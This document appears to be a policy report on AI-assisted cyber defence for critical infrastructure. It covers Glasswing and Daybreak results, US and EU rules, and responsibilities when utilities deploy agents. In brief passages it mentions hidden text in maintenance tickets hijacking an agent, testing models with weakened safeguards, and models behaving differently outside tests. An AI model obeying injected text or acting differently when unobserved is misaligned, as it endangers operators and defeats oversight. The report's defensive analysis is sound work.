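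Anthropic gave three explanations for the low number of fixes: most of the 90-day periods were still running, some maintainers fix weaknesses without announcing it, and the people who handle such reports already had too much to do. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objected that almost nothing had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust data it would not release. Anthropic said it withheld details because publishing them would help attackers, which is also the reasoning behind coordinated disclosure. But without those details, outsiders have to take much of the early record on trust.

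Nearly five months after the launch, Garrity (2026) published a partial outside check, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, based on Anthropic's public ledger of the weaknesses it had disclosed. By then the company claimed 26,153 findings of all severities. The ledger listed 2,736 of them, of which 202 were fixed and 245 withdrawn. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes, and Garrity could not reconcile the two figures. He works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software weaknesses, but his counts come from Anthropic's published records.

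The equivalent figures for 22 May, compiled by the Cloud Security Alliance, were 1,596 weaknesses reported to 281 projects and 97 confirmed fixes. The number of fixes had therefore at least doubled over the summer, but even on the higher count, fewer than 2 in 100 findings had led to a fix. Anthropic had told maintainers about only a tenth of the findings, so a fairer measure is how many of the weaknesses reported by 22 May had been fixed, since the 90 days for those had run out or nearly run out. Even if all 421 fixes belonged to that group, nearly three-quarters of it would still have had no confirmed fix.

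Garrity also compared severity ratings for the weaknesses that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Operators use severity to decide which fixes justify an outage, so a grid company that took Claude's ratings at face value might schedule almost twice as many urgent shutdowns as it needed.

A "fix" in these counts also means only that the maintainers have corrected their code. Mythos Preview found a weakness in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, which would have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine. The maintainers have repaired the library, but a device with an older copy stays vulnerable until its manufacturer issues an update and its owner installs it. None of the Glasswing figures measures whether operators such as waterworks have installed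 the updates that protect them.

Companies can fix weaknesses faster in code they own. Anthropic also sells Claude Security, a scanning tool that runs on its publicly available models, and the tool helped fix more than 2,100 weaknesses in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes the faster pace to businesses repairing their own software instead of waiting for volunteers to do it. A maker of industrial controllers can also write its own fixes, but its customers still have to install them.

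### How the three programmes compare

Anthropic and OpenAI have set up their programmes quite differently. The table draws mainly on the companies' own accounts, including OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) and Anthropic's (2026) launch announcement for its October programme.

| | Project Glasswing | Daybreak | Critical Infrastructure Defense Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 50 organisations from April 2026, about 150 more from June | 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces by September 2026 | 11 founding partners that serve operators |
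| Access | Claude Mythos Preview before general release | Blue tier: mainline models. Red tier: specialised cyber models | Anthropic's frontier models, for work on customers' systems |
| Staff support | Shared tools and methods | Training and technical help, including a pilot for water systems | On-site engineers and threat research |
| Cost | Up to $100 million in credits at launch | $1 billion in subsidised access and support, meant to last six months | Anthropic has not specified who pays for computing |
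| Reported results | 26,153 open-source findings, 202 or 421 fixed | 1,885 open-source findings, 458 fixes accepted | None at launch |

Daybreak is the broadest of the three. Its Blue tier covers ordinary defensive work, and its Red tier gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive jobs such as simulated attacks. The early users included security companies, defence organisations and law enforcement agencies. In September 2026 OpenAI turned its attention to operators with small budgets, and its priorities included water systems, grid operators, local governments and community banks. Later that month it extended the tools to Ukraine (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Gives Ukraine Daybreak AI Tools to Defend Critical Infrastructure*).

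Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) points out that the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products, so a utility can't spend it on a new firewall or another engineer. OpenAI also said that a meeting of utilities drew participants from 40 states who together serve more than half the US population, but attendance is weak evidence of how many of those utilities use Daybreak.

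After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, along with technical help. By its account, their teams reviewed code and settings, developed fixes and confirmed that they worked, without interrupting the water supply. This is encouraging because operators find it hardest to make repairs without interrupting service. But the account comes from OpenAI alone and does not separate fixes to office software from fixes to pump and valve controls, which are far riskier to change.

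For utilities without security staff, the most useful part of OpenAI's plan may be a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which serves American public bodies. The pilot combines access to Daybreak with training and hands-on help in checking and ranking findings and organising repairs. OpenAI has not said how many organisations are in the first group. The MS-ISAC already serves thousands, including utilities and public hospitals, so a method that works in the pilot could spread without OpenAI recruiting each utility. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) cautions that many operators also need more workers who understand how to protect physical systems, which a software subsidy does not provide.

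Daybreak's published results concern open-source software. OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed 65 projects, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* page lists 1,885 findings, 661 fixes written and 458 fixes that the maintainers accepted. About a quarter of the findings ended in an accepted fix, compared with under 2% for Glasswing. The rates are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects and the companies may count findings at different points. But the gap is large enough to suggest that working closely with a few projects and handing over tested fixes produces more repairs per finding than scanning as widely as possible.

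### Why the October programme works through suppliers

By October, Anthropic had conceded that Glasswing had not "yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Its new programme deals mainly with companies that already protect industrial systems, rather than with utilities. Anthropic gives these companies models, engineers and threat research, and they find and repair weaknesses for their customers. Of the 11 founding partners, Hitachi and Rockwell Automation make industrial equipment; Dragos, Nozomi Networks, Insane Cyber, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks are security companies; and PwC, Deloitte, Accenture and Booz Allen are consultancies. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*, Anthropic describes all 11 as firms that operators already rely on.

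There are good practical reasons for this arrangement. Vendors already have to test fixes for their industrial equipment. A repair by an equipment maker can also reach every plant that uses the product, whereas help for one utility usually stays with that utility. This matters for widely used equipment such as Rockwell Automation's. Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) mentions a government advisory about Iranian-backed hackers who had disrupted Rockwell equipment in several American infrastructure sectors. Finally, a developer can vet a few dozen suppliers with some care, but it could hardly do the same for the tens of thousands of American water systems.

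Hitachi (2026) says the plan is to build Claude into the products and services that system integrators and security companies provide to operators. Hitachi will take part in working groups and contribute its knowledge of industrial equipment. Anthropic is starting with a small group of providers to learn which methods are practical, and admits that critical infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*).

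OpenAI has a similar arrangement for Daybreak. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a programme in which approved security firms use the models on a customer's behalf, and the customer never gets direct access. Depending on the job, OpenAI can require identity checks, a defined scope for each test, logging and human oversight. This means fewer organisations hold a dangerous tool, but it also makes the operator dependent on a supplier, and a small utility that can't afford a security firm benefits less.

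Anthropic does offer some support directly to public bodies. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* reports that smaller state, local, tribal and territorial governments can apply for up to $100,000 each in credits, and that larger bodies, including power and water districts, may also get places. If every recipient took the full $100,000, the $15 million would cover 150 recipients. Anthropic has since said that it has given models and technical support to more than half of US states, but that support may not reach the states' water utilities.

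Sabin (2026) noted in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* that, at the launch, Anthropic had not specified whether partners would get the models free or who would cover the computing costs. Johnson describes both companies' defensive programmes as free, which may be true of the earlier ones but doesn't establish whether this one is. After the Glasswing credits, Mythos Preview was to cost $25 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads) and $125 per million output tokens, according to AllMind's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity initiative*. At those prices, a scan that read 100 million tokens and wrote 10 million would cost $3,750. That would be a negligible sum for Rockwell but might matter to a town utility, particularly if its security firm repeated the scan every month and added its own fees for checking the results.

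The second question is how partners will test fixes without interrupting service. A supplier can try a fix on spare equipment in a laboratory, but an old plant often has combinations of devices and settings that no laboratory reproduces. In November, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, a group of large American companies, warned that a change intended to improve a system can itself interrupt service, and that the current volume of upgrades makes careful testing and staged rollouts especially important (*Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs*, Business News This Week). Finding flaws faster adds to that volume. If a supplier sends a grid company ten fixes a month instead of one, the company risks an interruption ten times a month.

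The same trade-off between speed and care appears in OSS Scanner, the free service for open-source projects that Anthropic launched on the same day. Projects that sign up get regular scans, and the reports go straight to the maintainers without a human check. Anthropic caps its liability at $1,000, Constantin reports. Skipping the human check is reasonable for maintainers who asked for raw findings, because it is the slowest step, but they then have to check the findings themselves. Garrity reports that when the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined five findings from Mythos, only one was a real security weakness. Five findings are too few to estimate an error rate, but the maintainer had to spend time on each one.

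### The dispute over who gets access

Makers of industrial equipment and their trade groups complained about Glasswing within weeks of its launch. Four people familiar with the discussions told Nextgov/FCW that these firms resented being left out of the first round, which had favoured technology and finance. One of them said the people who decided on access "weren't thinking in those terms". American Water, one of the largest water utilities in the US, was among the organisations that discussed Mythos with the White House's cybersecurity office.

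Anthropic partly addressed the complaint in June, when it admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries. Many were suppliers, and the new group covered power, water, healthcare and communications. Hitachi joined that month, and Nozomi Networks, which specialises in monitoring industrial systems, followed in July (Tarre, 2026, *Nozomi joins Anthropic's Project Glasswing on OT security*). But a firm that joined in July had three months less than Microsoft to search its products.

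Vaibhav Garg, who directs cybersecurity research at the internet provider Comcast, accepts that access has to grow in stages, but argues that private AI companies should not decide a matter of public interest on their own. He wants "a public and transparent and well-coordinated process", and warns that without one, the companies might leave out organisations that infrastructure depends on. Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* (2026) reports that the other members of his panel broadly agreed that the existing system was inadequate.

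Anthropic argues for narrow access because the same skills serve attack and defence, and in June it knew of no developer with safeguards precise enough to allow one use and block the other. But it expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, and said it would give priority to more infrastructure providers. It also planned to expand its Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals use its models with fewer restrictions for specific defensive tasks. OpenAI admits many more organisations but gives its strongest models only to those that pass further checks.

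Garg compared his proposal to the development of coordinated vulnerability disclosure in the 1990s. The comparison is useful, but the two problems differ. A weakness in a particular controller is reported first to the company that makes it, whereas a model that can find weaknesses in almost any software has no obvious first recipient. Somebody has to choose who gets access first, and the choice favours some suppliers over others. Under coordinated disclosure, a maker that ignores a warning also knows that the finder will publish after 90 days, but an AI developer faces no similar deadline for answering an equipment maker that asks for access.

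Developers could borrow from vulnerability disclosure policies and run a public process for early access without opening the model to everyone. They could publish the criteria for admission, set a deadline for answering applications, and let a sector's information-sharing centre nominate suppliers they have missed. They would not have to reveal who had been admitted or what weaknesses had been found. The process would take time and staff, and attackers could use the published criteria to pose as eligible applicants, but disclosure policies have similar drawbacks and the industry has accepted them.

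It is also unclear how long narrow access will remain useful. Daniel Castro, who heads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told the same panel that China was three to six months behind and that America's adversaries would soon have the technology whatever the United States did. If he is right, restricting the model gives defenders a few months, which will help only if the organisations with access use them to make repairs that reach operators. Amy Robertson of MITRE, an American research organisation and defence contractor, thought a 30-day window for government review might be enough to find some of the worst problems but was far too short to prepare defenders to respond.

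Wider access would help some operators more than others. Garg himself pointed out that an organisation has to run the model, check its findings, rank the repairs and carry them out at scale, and that many lack the means. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official, told Nextgov/FCW that firms with access still need to decide where to start. A water system with three employees would gain little from access to Mythos Preview. Leaving out a supplier does more damage, because all of its customers keep the weaknesses it might have found. The critics' case is therefore strongest for suppliers, and the October programme suggests that Anthropic has come to a similar view.

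### How far these programmes prepare operators to run agents

All three programmes mostly supply defensive tools. Participants use the models to search code, check findings, write fixes, simulate attacks and examine suspicious activity. This helps operators with part of the threat from hostile outside agents. Searching for coding errors, for example, would not remove the default passwords that AI models exploited in Booz Allen's test. Alongside quick repairs, Anthropic recommends basic measures such as safer default settings, two-factor authentication and thorough logs, because these do not depend on any single fix arriving in time.

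The programmes offer much less to an operator that wants to run an agent itself. A water utility that plans to let an agent adjust its pumping schedule, for example, needs to know how the agent behaves when a sensor fails, which commands it should be unable to send, and whether staff can take over. Scanning the pump controller's software does not provide this information. A clean scan may even mislead the utility, since an agent with valid permission can make a harmful change through software that has no weaknesses.

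Some of the experience does carry over to supervising agents in a control room, because the tools are often agents themselves. In OpenAI's published design for what it calls a Defense Factory, for example, agents find weaknesses, check them and prepare tested fixes for people to review. A utility that takes part in the MS-ISAC pilot may learn how often such a system is wrong, how long a proper review takes and which records it needs to keep. But a proposed code fix usually isn't applied until someone reviews it, while a mistaken command to a pump takes effect at once, so review habits that work for code may be too slow for a control room.

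Even this benefit is smaller when AI companies work through suppliers. If a security firm runs the model and sends the utility a list of repairs, the firm's staff gain the experience. The utility may get safer equipment, which is the programme's purpose, without learning how to supervise an agent.

Pre-release access could also serve this second purpose. A developer could let a few grid companies and water utilities try an unreleased model on recorded plant data, in a simulator disconnected from live equipment, and report where its advice was unsafe. The developer would learn about failures that tests of hacking skill do not reveal, and the operators could decide what to forbid before a vendor offered them a product based on the model. The trial would need different participants from Glasswing's, including control-room staff and process engineers as well as security specialists. It would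 also carry less risk of misuse, because the operators could keep the model's cyber safeguards on.

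## What do governments arrange and require?

Since June 2026 the US government has had a formal, voluntary arrangement for examining the most capable AI models before other organisations get them and helping developers choose which organisations get early access next. Most binding duties fall on operators and come from cybersecurity law, which applies whether or not an operator uses AI. The European Union has also written rules for AI that protects infrastructure, but it has postponed them until December 2027.

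### The American order of June 2026

President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. It applies to "covered frontier models", a category that depends only on a model's hacking ability, which federal agencies measure with a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, in consultation with CISA's director and others. A utility therefore can't tell in advance which models the order will cover. The order doesn't cover a model that is poor at hacking but gives dangerous advice about chlorine dosing.

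Under the order, a developer may ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and may work with the government to choose those partners. The order expressly rules out reading these provisions as creating a licence or permit.

Several press accounts differ from this text. Participation is voluntary, but Broadband Breakfast wrote that the order requires a 30-day review. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) and CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models* placed the 30 days before a model's public release. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) gets both points right.

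The second error matters to operators. If a developer gives a model to the government on 1 March and uses the full period, trusted partners receive it on 31 March. The public release comes later, on a date the developer chooses. It could be the following week or in June, because the order sets no minimum time between the partners' access and the public release. Suppliers and operators would have to make their repairs between those two dates.

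The review in the order is also limited. The order provides for access, with safeguards for confidentiality and intellectual property, but it lists no tests, requires no report and gives the government no power to stop a release. Agencies had to work out the details with developers in a separate framework. Officials finished it in August, but the government had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders can't check how the 30-day period works in practice.

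The choice of trusted partners is just as opaque. Mondaq points out that the order gives no criteria for it, and the order doesn't set out an application procedure either. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told CBN that the scheme was a step in the right direction but gave the NSA's director too much discretion. He feared that the government could use it against companies it was in dispute with, such as Anthropic. An equipment maker that Glasswing left out now has a second party to lobby, but the order doesn't explain what either party is looking for.

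Small operators may get more from another clause. It directs the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), through CISA, to help state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate". The order also directs the federal budget office to look for grant money, but only for applicants developing AI tools that detect weaknesses. Glasswing's figures suggest that detection is no longer the main bottleneck, so money for checking and installing fixes would probably have helped operators more.

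### Is 30 days long enough?

Amy Robertson of MITRE accepted that 30 days might be long enough to reveal some of the worst problems, but she did not think it was long enough to "mature any type of cyber defense ecosystem". She and others on the Broadband Breakfast panel said that defenders also need time to confirm and rank the findings and to coordinate repairs across providers, and that none of this can be done in a month.

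The administration does not appear to have answered her. An earlier draft of the order gave the government longer, up to 90 days, Prairie Public reports. Trump called off a planned signing in May because he worried the order would weaken the American lead over China. CBN suggests a longer wait might have seemed too burdensome in such a competitive industry. Another member of the panel, Daniel Castro, worried that although the order rejects an approval process like the one for medicines, a future administration could use it as the basis for one. A longer window would have made that fear more plausible.

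Robertson is right about repairs, but 90 days would not have been long enough for industrial equipment either, because operators can wait longer than that for a planned outage. Few developers would volunteer to hold back a finished model until then. A month is still long enough for the government to find the most dangerous weaknesses, warn the makers of the affected products and tell operators to take temporary precautions, such as switching off remote access to a controller. Her objection applies more strongly to the partners' period, which can be as short as the developer likes.

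### A clearinghouse for weaknesses

The order also called for a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software weaknesses. The White House (2026) launched it in July as Gold Eagle. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it with AI developers and infrastructure companies.

Anyone can report a weakness to Gold Eagle through VINCE, an existing platform that the government runs with Carnegie Mellon University, Cybersecurity Dive reported. According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley Rein, Gold Eagle is then meant to remove duplicate reports, check whether the weakness is real, rank it by urgency, and pass the result to the software's supplier and to operators and federal agencies that need to act. CISA intends Gold Eagle to supplement private programmes, according to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber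 Defense*. An operator under attack still has to report the incident through the usual channels.

A clearinghouse is a sensible response to the backlog that Glasswing exposed. If 200 organisations scan the same encryption library with the same model, many of them will find the same flaw, and without a clearinghouse the library's volunteers could receive dozens of reports about it. Ranking the findings should help operators too. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, told a security conference in August that the volume of findings required "ruthless prioritization".

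Gold Eagle's benefit to industrial operators is less certain. Gold Eagle concentrates on open-source software, as Cybersecurity Dive notes, while the code in a pump controller is often proprietary. The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank weaknesses, but gave no figures. Participation is voluntary, and a company that wants to join must first work out what legal protection it would have. CISA can order federal civilian agencies to fix a weakness, but those orders generally do not apply to private firms, so a Gold Eagle warning is only advice to a privately owned grid company.

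Some states have added their own measures. In August, California announced an AI Cyber Defense Program to help find weaknesses, strengthen networks and respond to incidents in state systems and critical infrastructure. New York's financial regulator advised the firms it supervises to review whether they fix weaknesses quickly enough, Wiley Rein reports.

### Who tests unreleased models, and who learns the results

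The US government was already testing unreleased models before the June order, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST. CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the work as evaluating models before release and researching AI security.

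By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers may supply a version of the model with weaker safeguards, as The AI Tea's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing* explains. This lets testers measure what the model could do for an attacker who had bypassed the safeguards. In the autumn the government renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

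Operators benefit from these tests mainly indirectly. A developer that learns of a dangerous ability can strengthen the model's safeguards or delay its release. There is no publicly known channel for sending the finding itself to a water utility, or even to the maker of its controllers. Under the June order, agencies are to share the NSA's classified assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but that clause does not mention operators.

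CAISSI could reach them by publishing, but it may have stopped doing even that. It has not released its regular assessments for months and has no permanent head, according to HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*. That page is an aggregator's rewrite of another outlet's report, so its details may be unreliable. It puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, which is little for an organisation that has to keep up with five of the largest AI developers.

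Some secrecy is justified, but operators don't need a full account of how a model attacked a controller. A useful warning could give just the affected product family, the fact that a forthcoming model can exploit it, and a recommendation to disable remote programming until the manufacturer issues a fix. The sectors already have channels for such a message. For example, WaterISAC, the information-sharing centre for American water utilities, told its members about Gold Eagle two days after the launch (*White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*, 2026).

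In late September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document pledging to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports. This pledge is also voluntary. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR it was very difficult to make test results informative beyond the settings of the test. An operator should therefore treat a good result as evidence about the model under those conditions, since the model may behave differently once a vendor has connected it to a plant's alarms and maintenance records.

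### The planned information-sharing centre

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) to share intelligence on AI-related security threats across all infrastructure sectors. DHS would lead it, working with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Most existing information-sharing centres serve a single sector. If an electricity company discovered that hidden text in maintenance tickets could hijack its agent, the AI-ISAC could warn hospitals and railways that use agents built on the same model.

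There is no clear public sign that the AI-ISAC has opened. The June 2026 order that created the clearinghouse doesn't mention the centre, and Wiley Rein's September analysis doesn't list it among the federal, state and private schemes that companies might join. The most cautious conclusion is that the centre was still a plan, at least as far as operators could tell.

Gold Eagle does part of the job by handling software flaws, which suppliers can fix. The hijacked maintenance agent is a different kind of problem, because every program in the chain may be working as its makers intended. Other operators need to know what method the attacker used, how staff noticed it and which permissions made it harmful. A database of software flaws also has no obvious place for a near-miss in which a technician rejected an agent's dangerous recommendation in time. The sector ISACs can pass on such reports,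 but someone would have to carry them between sectors.

### Risk assessments that did not measure risk

To direct help to the operators who need it most, a government has to know where AI could do the greatest damage. A 2023 executive order by President Biden required the federal agencies responsible for each infrastructure sector to assess the risks from AI every year. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the first assessments in *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (December 2024).

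All of the assessments identified ways their sectors might use AI, but none fully evaluated the level of risk, because none combined the likelihood of an event with the size of the harm it would cause. Without that measure, the agencies could not fully match their proposed precautions to the risks.

Comparing risks requires estimating both how likely each failure is and how many people it would affect. Suppose one agent error has a 1 in 100 chance each year of cutting off water to 50,000 people, and another has a 1 in 10 chance of affecting 1,000 people. The expected number of people affected each year is 500 for the first error and 100 for the second. An unranked list of possible failures would give the two equal weight, and a list ordered by likelihood would put the less harmful one first. Real estimates would be far less precise, especially for agents with almost no operating record, but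 even a rough range would help an agency decide what to pay for first.

The agencies had only 90 days for the work, and GAO put much of the blame on incomplete guidance from DHS. DHS issued a better template in August 2024, but it still did not fully cover the likelihood of a risk. GAO recommended that DHS close the remaining gaps quickly, and DHS agreed. CISA officials planned another update for that November.

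In January 2025, a month after the report, Trump revoked the order that had required the yearly assessments. DHS could still improve its template, but the agencies were no longer specifically instructed to fill it in. It is unclear whether any of them has since produced an assessment that measures both likelihood and harm. The need to assess these risks remains. Geller (2026) reported in *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action* that Andersen told CISA's leaders, in a memo of 2 November 2026, to focus on understanding risky dependencies between different kinds of infrastructure.

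### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's preamble describes these components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function. It gives water pressure monitoring as an example and excludes components used only for cybersecurity.

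An agent that watches the pressure in a water main and closes a valve to prevent a burst would probably qualify, while one that answers customers' questions about bills would not. An agent that schedules pumps for the hours when electricity is cheap is harder to classify. Its purpose is to save money, but the Act's general definition of a safety component includes components whose failure endangers people or property, and a bad schedule could empty the tank that firefighters depend on. The operator would have to settle the classification before buying the agent, because it determines what the operator can demand from the vendor.

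The supplier of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, document it, build in logging and make human oversight possible. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. The operator must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. If the operator has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must stop using it and inform the supplier. A serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure must normally be reported to the authorities within two days. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

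The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for the infrastructure category and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as many medical devices. A hospital may therefore have to wait longer than a waterworks for the same protection.

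If a system is already on the market when the duties begin, they apply to it only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. The exemption for existing systems could matter a great deal for long-lived plant equipment. It may matter less for agents, because vendors often replace the underlying models and a new model could count as a significant change.

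Most medium-sized and large EU operators in sectors such as energy, transport, health and drinking water already have duties under the NIS2 Directive, a cybersecurity law. Member states had to write it into national law by October 2024. These operators must manage the risks to their networks, including those from suppliers. They must also secure any agent connected to their networks, whatever its status under the AI Act. If a significant incident occurs, they must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. Many of the smallest waterworks, however, are below the directive's size limits.

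The Cyber Resilience Act applies to makers of digital products, including industrial controllers. Since 11 September 2026 they have had to report weaknesses that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027 they will also have to design their products securely and provide security updates for a defined period. This law addresses the remediation problem most directly, because it requires the manufacturer to supply the fix.

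The three laws are partly coordinated. A high-risk AI product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements generally counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement too, so its maker doesn't have to prove compliance twice. The AI Act also limits duplicate incident reports by suppliers that already have equivalent reporting duties under another EU law. But neither cybersecurity law replaces the AI Act's requirements for human oversight.

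The AI Act also applies to the developers of the most capable models. Since August 2025, they have had to test these models (including with simulated attacks), reduce any large-scale risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. The duties should make a model safer for everyone, but they don't require the developer to give operators early access or a warning.

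### The United Kingdom and Australia

Neither country has an equivalent of the AI Act. Britain relies on AISI to test models before release under voluntary arrangements with developers, which looked fragile in September 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked the two companies to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. Neither company had confirmed this to ITPro. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model within the United States. AISI had, however, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

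A senior American official said the administration wanted to secure US systems before developers shared the models with partners, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. This is understandable for the US, but a British grid company may run the same controllers as an American one and would get its warning later. The episode suggests that a voluntary scheme can strongly influence developers when the request comes from their own government.

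The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require British operators of essential services to take proportionate security measures and report significant incidents within 72 hours. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would extend such duties to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' IT. It would also require a first notification of incidents within 24 hours. The bill could therefore cover some of the vendors who install AI agents for operators.

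Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 requires the operators of many important assets to keep a written programme for managing risks, including cyber and supply-chain risks. They must report a cyber incident within 12 hours if it significantly affects an essential service, and within 72 hours if its effect is smaller. Guidance on agents, such as the Australian Signals Directorate's, is advisory, but an operator that ignored it would find it harder to show that its risk programme was adequate.

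### Who has to do what

The table separates AI developers from operators and from the vendors and manufacturers between them. "Advises" includes voluntary schemes whose members can leave.

| Arrangement | AI developers | Vendors and manufacturers | Operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of June 2026: early access | Voluntary | May become trusted partners | May become trusted partners |
| Gold Eagle | Voluntary | Advises | Advises |
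| US and UK testing before release | Voluntary | No role | No role |
| White House document of September 2026 | Voluntary | No role | No role |
| EU AI Act: most capable models | Binds since August 2025 | No role | No role |
| EU AI Act: safety components | Binds if it supplies the system | Binds from December 2027 | Binds from December 2027 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Binds for products it makes | Binds, in stages from September 2026 | No role |
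| EU NIS2 Directive | No direct duty in most cases | Binds some IT service providers | Binds medium-sized and large operators now |
| UK regulations of 2018 | No direct duty in most cases | Binds some digital services | Binds operators of essential services now |
| Australian act of 2018 | No direct duty in most cases | Binds some data businesses | Binds many operators now |
| Guidance from CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate | Advises | Advises | Advises |

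Operators have the heaviest duties but usually know the least about the model inside an agent. A European waterworks must give warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, but none of these arrangements requires the developer of a model that can attack its pumps to warn the waterworks before releasing the model. The order of June 2026 could narrow that gap if the government used its 30 days to prepare warnings for operators and persuaded developers to leave partners enough time for repairs. The existing text permits these steps but does not require them.

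## Who is responsible for what when an operator uses an AI agent?

A water utility that uses an AI agent usually depends on three other companies: the AI developer, the vendor and a cloud provider, which runs the model in a data centre. The utility is responsible to its customers for the water supply, but any of the other three can change what the agent does. American guidance on how to divide the responsibility is voluntary, so much of the division depends on the contracts between them.

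### What each company needs to know and cannot see

A utility might use an agent to plan when its pumps run. The agent fills a storage tank overnight, when electricity is cheap, to help meet demand in the morning.

The developer first hands the model to the cloud provider, which needs to know how to protect the weights, how much computing power the model requires and which versions to keep running. The provider can see the vendor's account but usually doesn't know that a waterworks depends on it, so it has no reason to restore that account first after a breakdown. Under a draft NIST guide, the companies that run AI data centres, their tenants and the models' owners share responsibility for the data centres' security, according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*. The guide concerns the security of the computers, which does not prevent a model from producing a bad pump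 schedule.

The vendor then connects its product to the model. It needs to know which version answers its requests, what that version does badly and how long it will remain available. The vendor can test the model from outside, but it normally can't inspect the training data or find out why two versions behave differently. If its software always requests the newest version, the agent can change suddenly even if the vendor hasn't changed its code.

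The utility is the last to receive the product, and it needs to know which model is inside, what the agent can do, what data leaves the site and what happens if the connection fails. It usually sees only a schedule on a screen, and not the vendor's written instructions to the model, the version number or the names of the other suppliers.

The utility also has information that the vendor and developer lack. Its staff know that the tank has to be nearly full by six in the morning, but they may never have written this down because they have always filled it. The vendor can't build in a requirement it never heard about, and the developer doesn't know the tank exists.

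An operator can shorten the chain by running an open-weight model on its own computers. Nobody else can then change the model, but the operator takes over the cloud provider's work, which few small utilities could manage.

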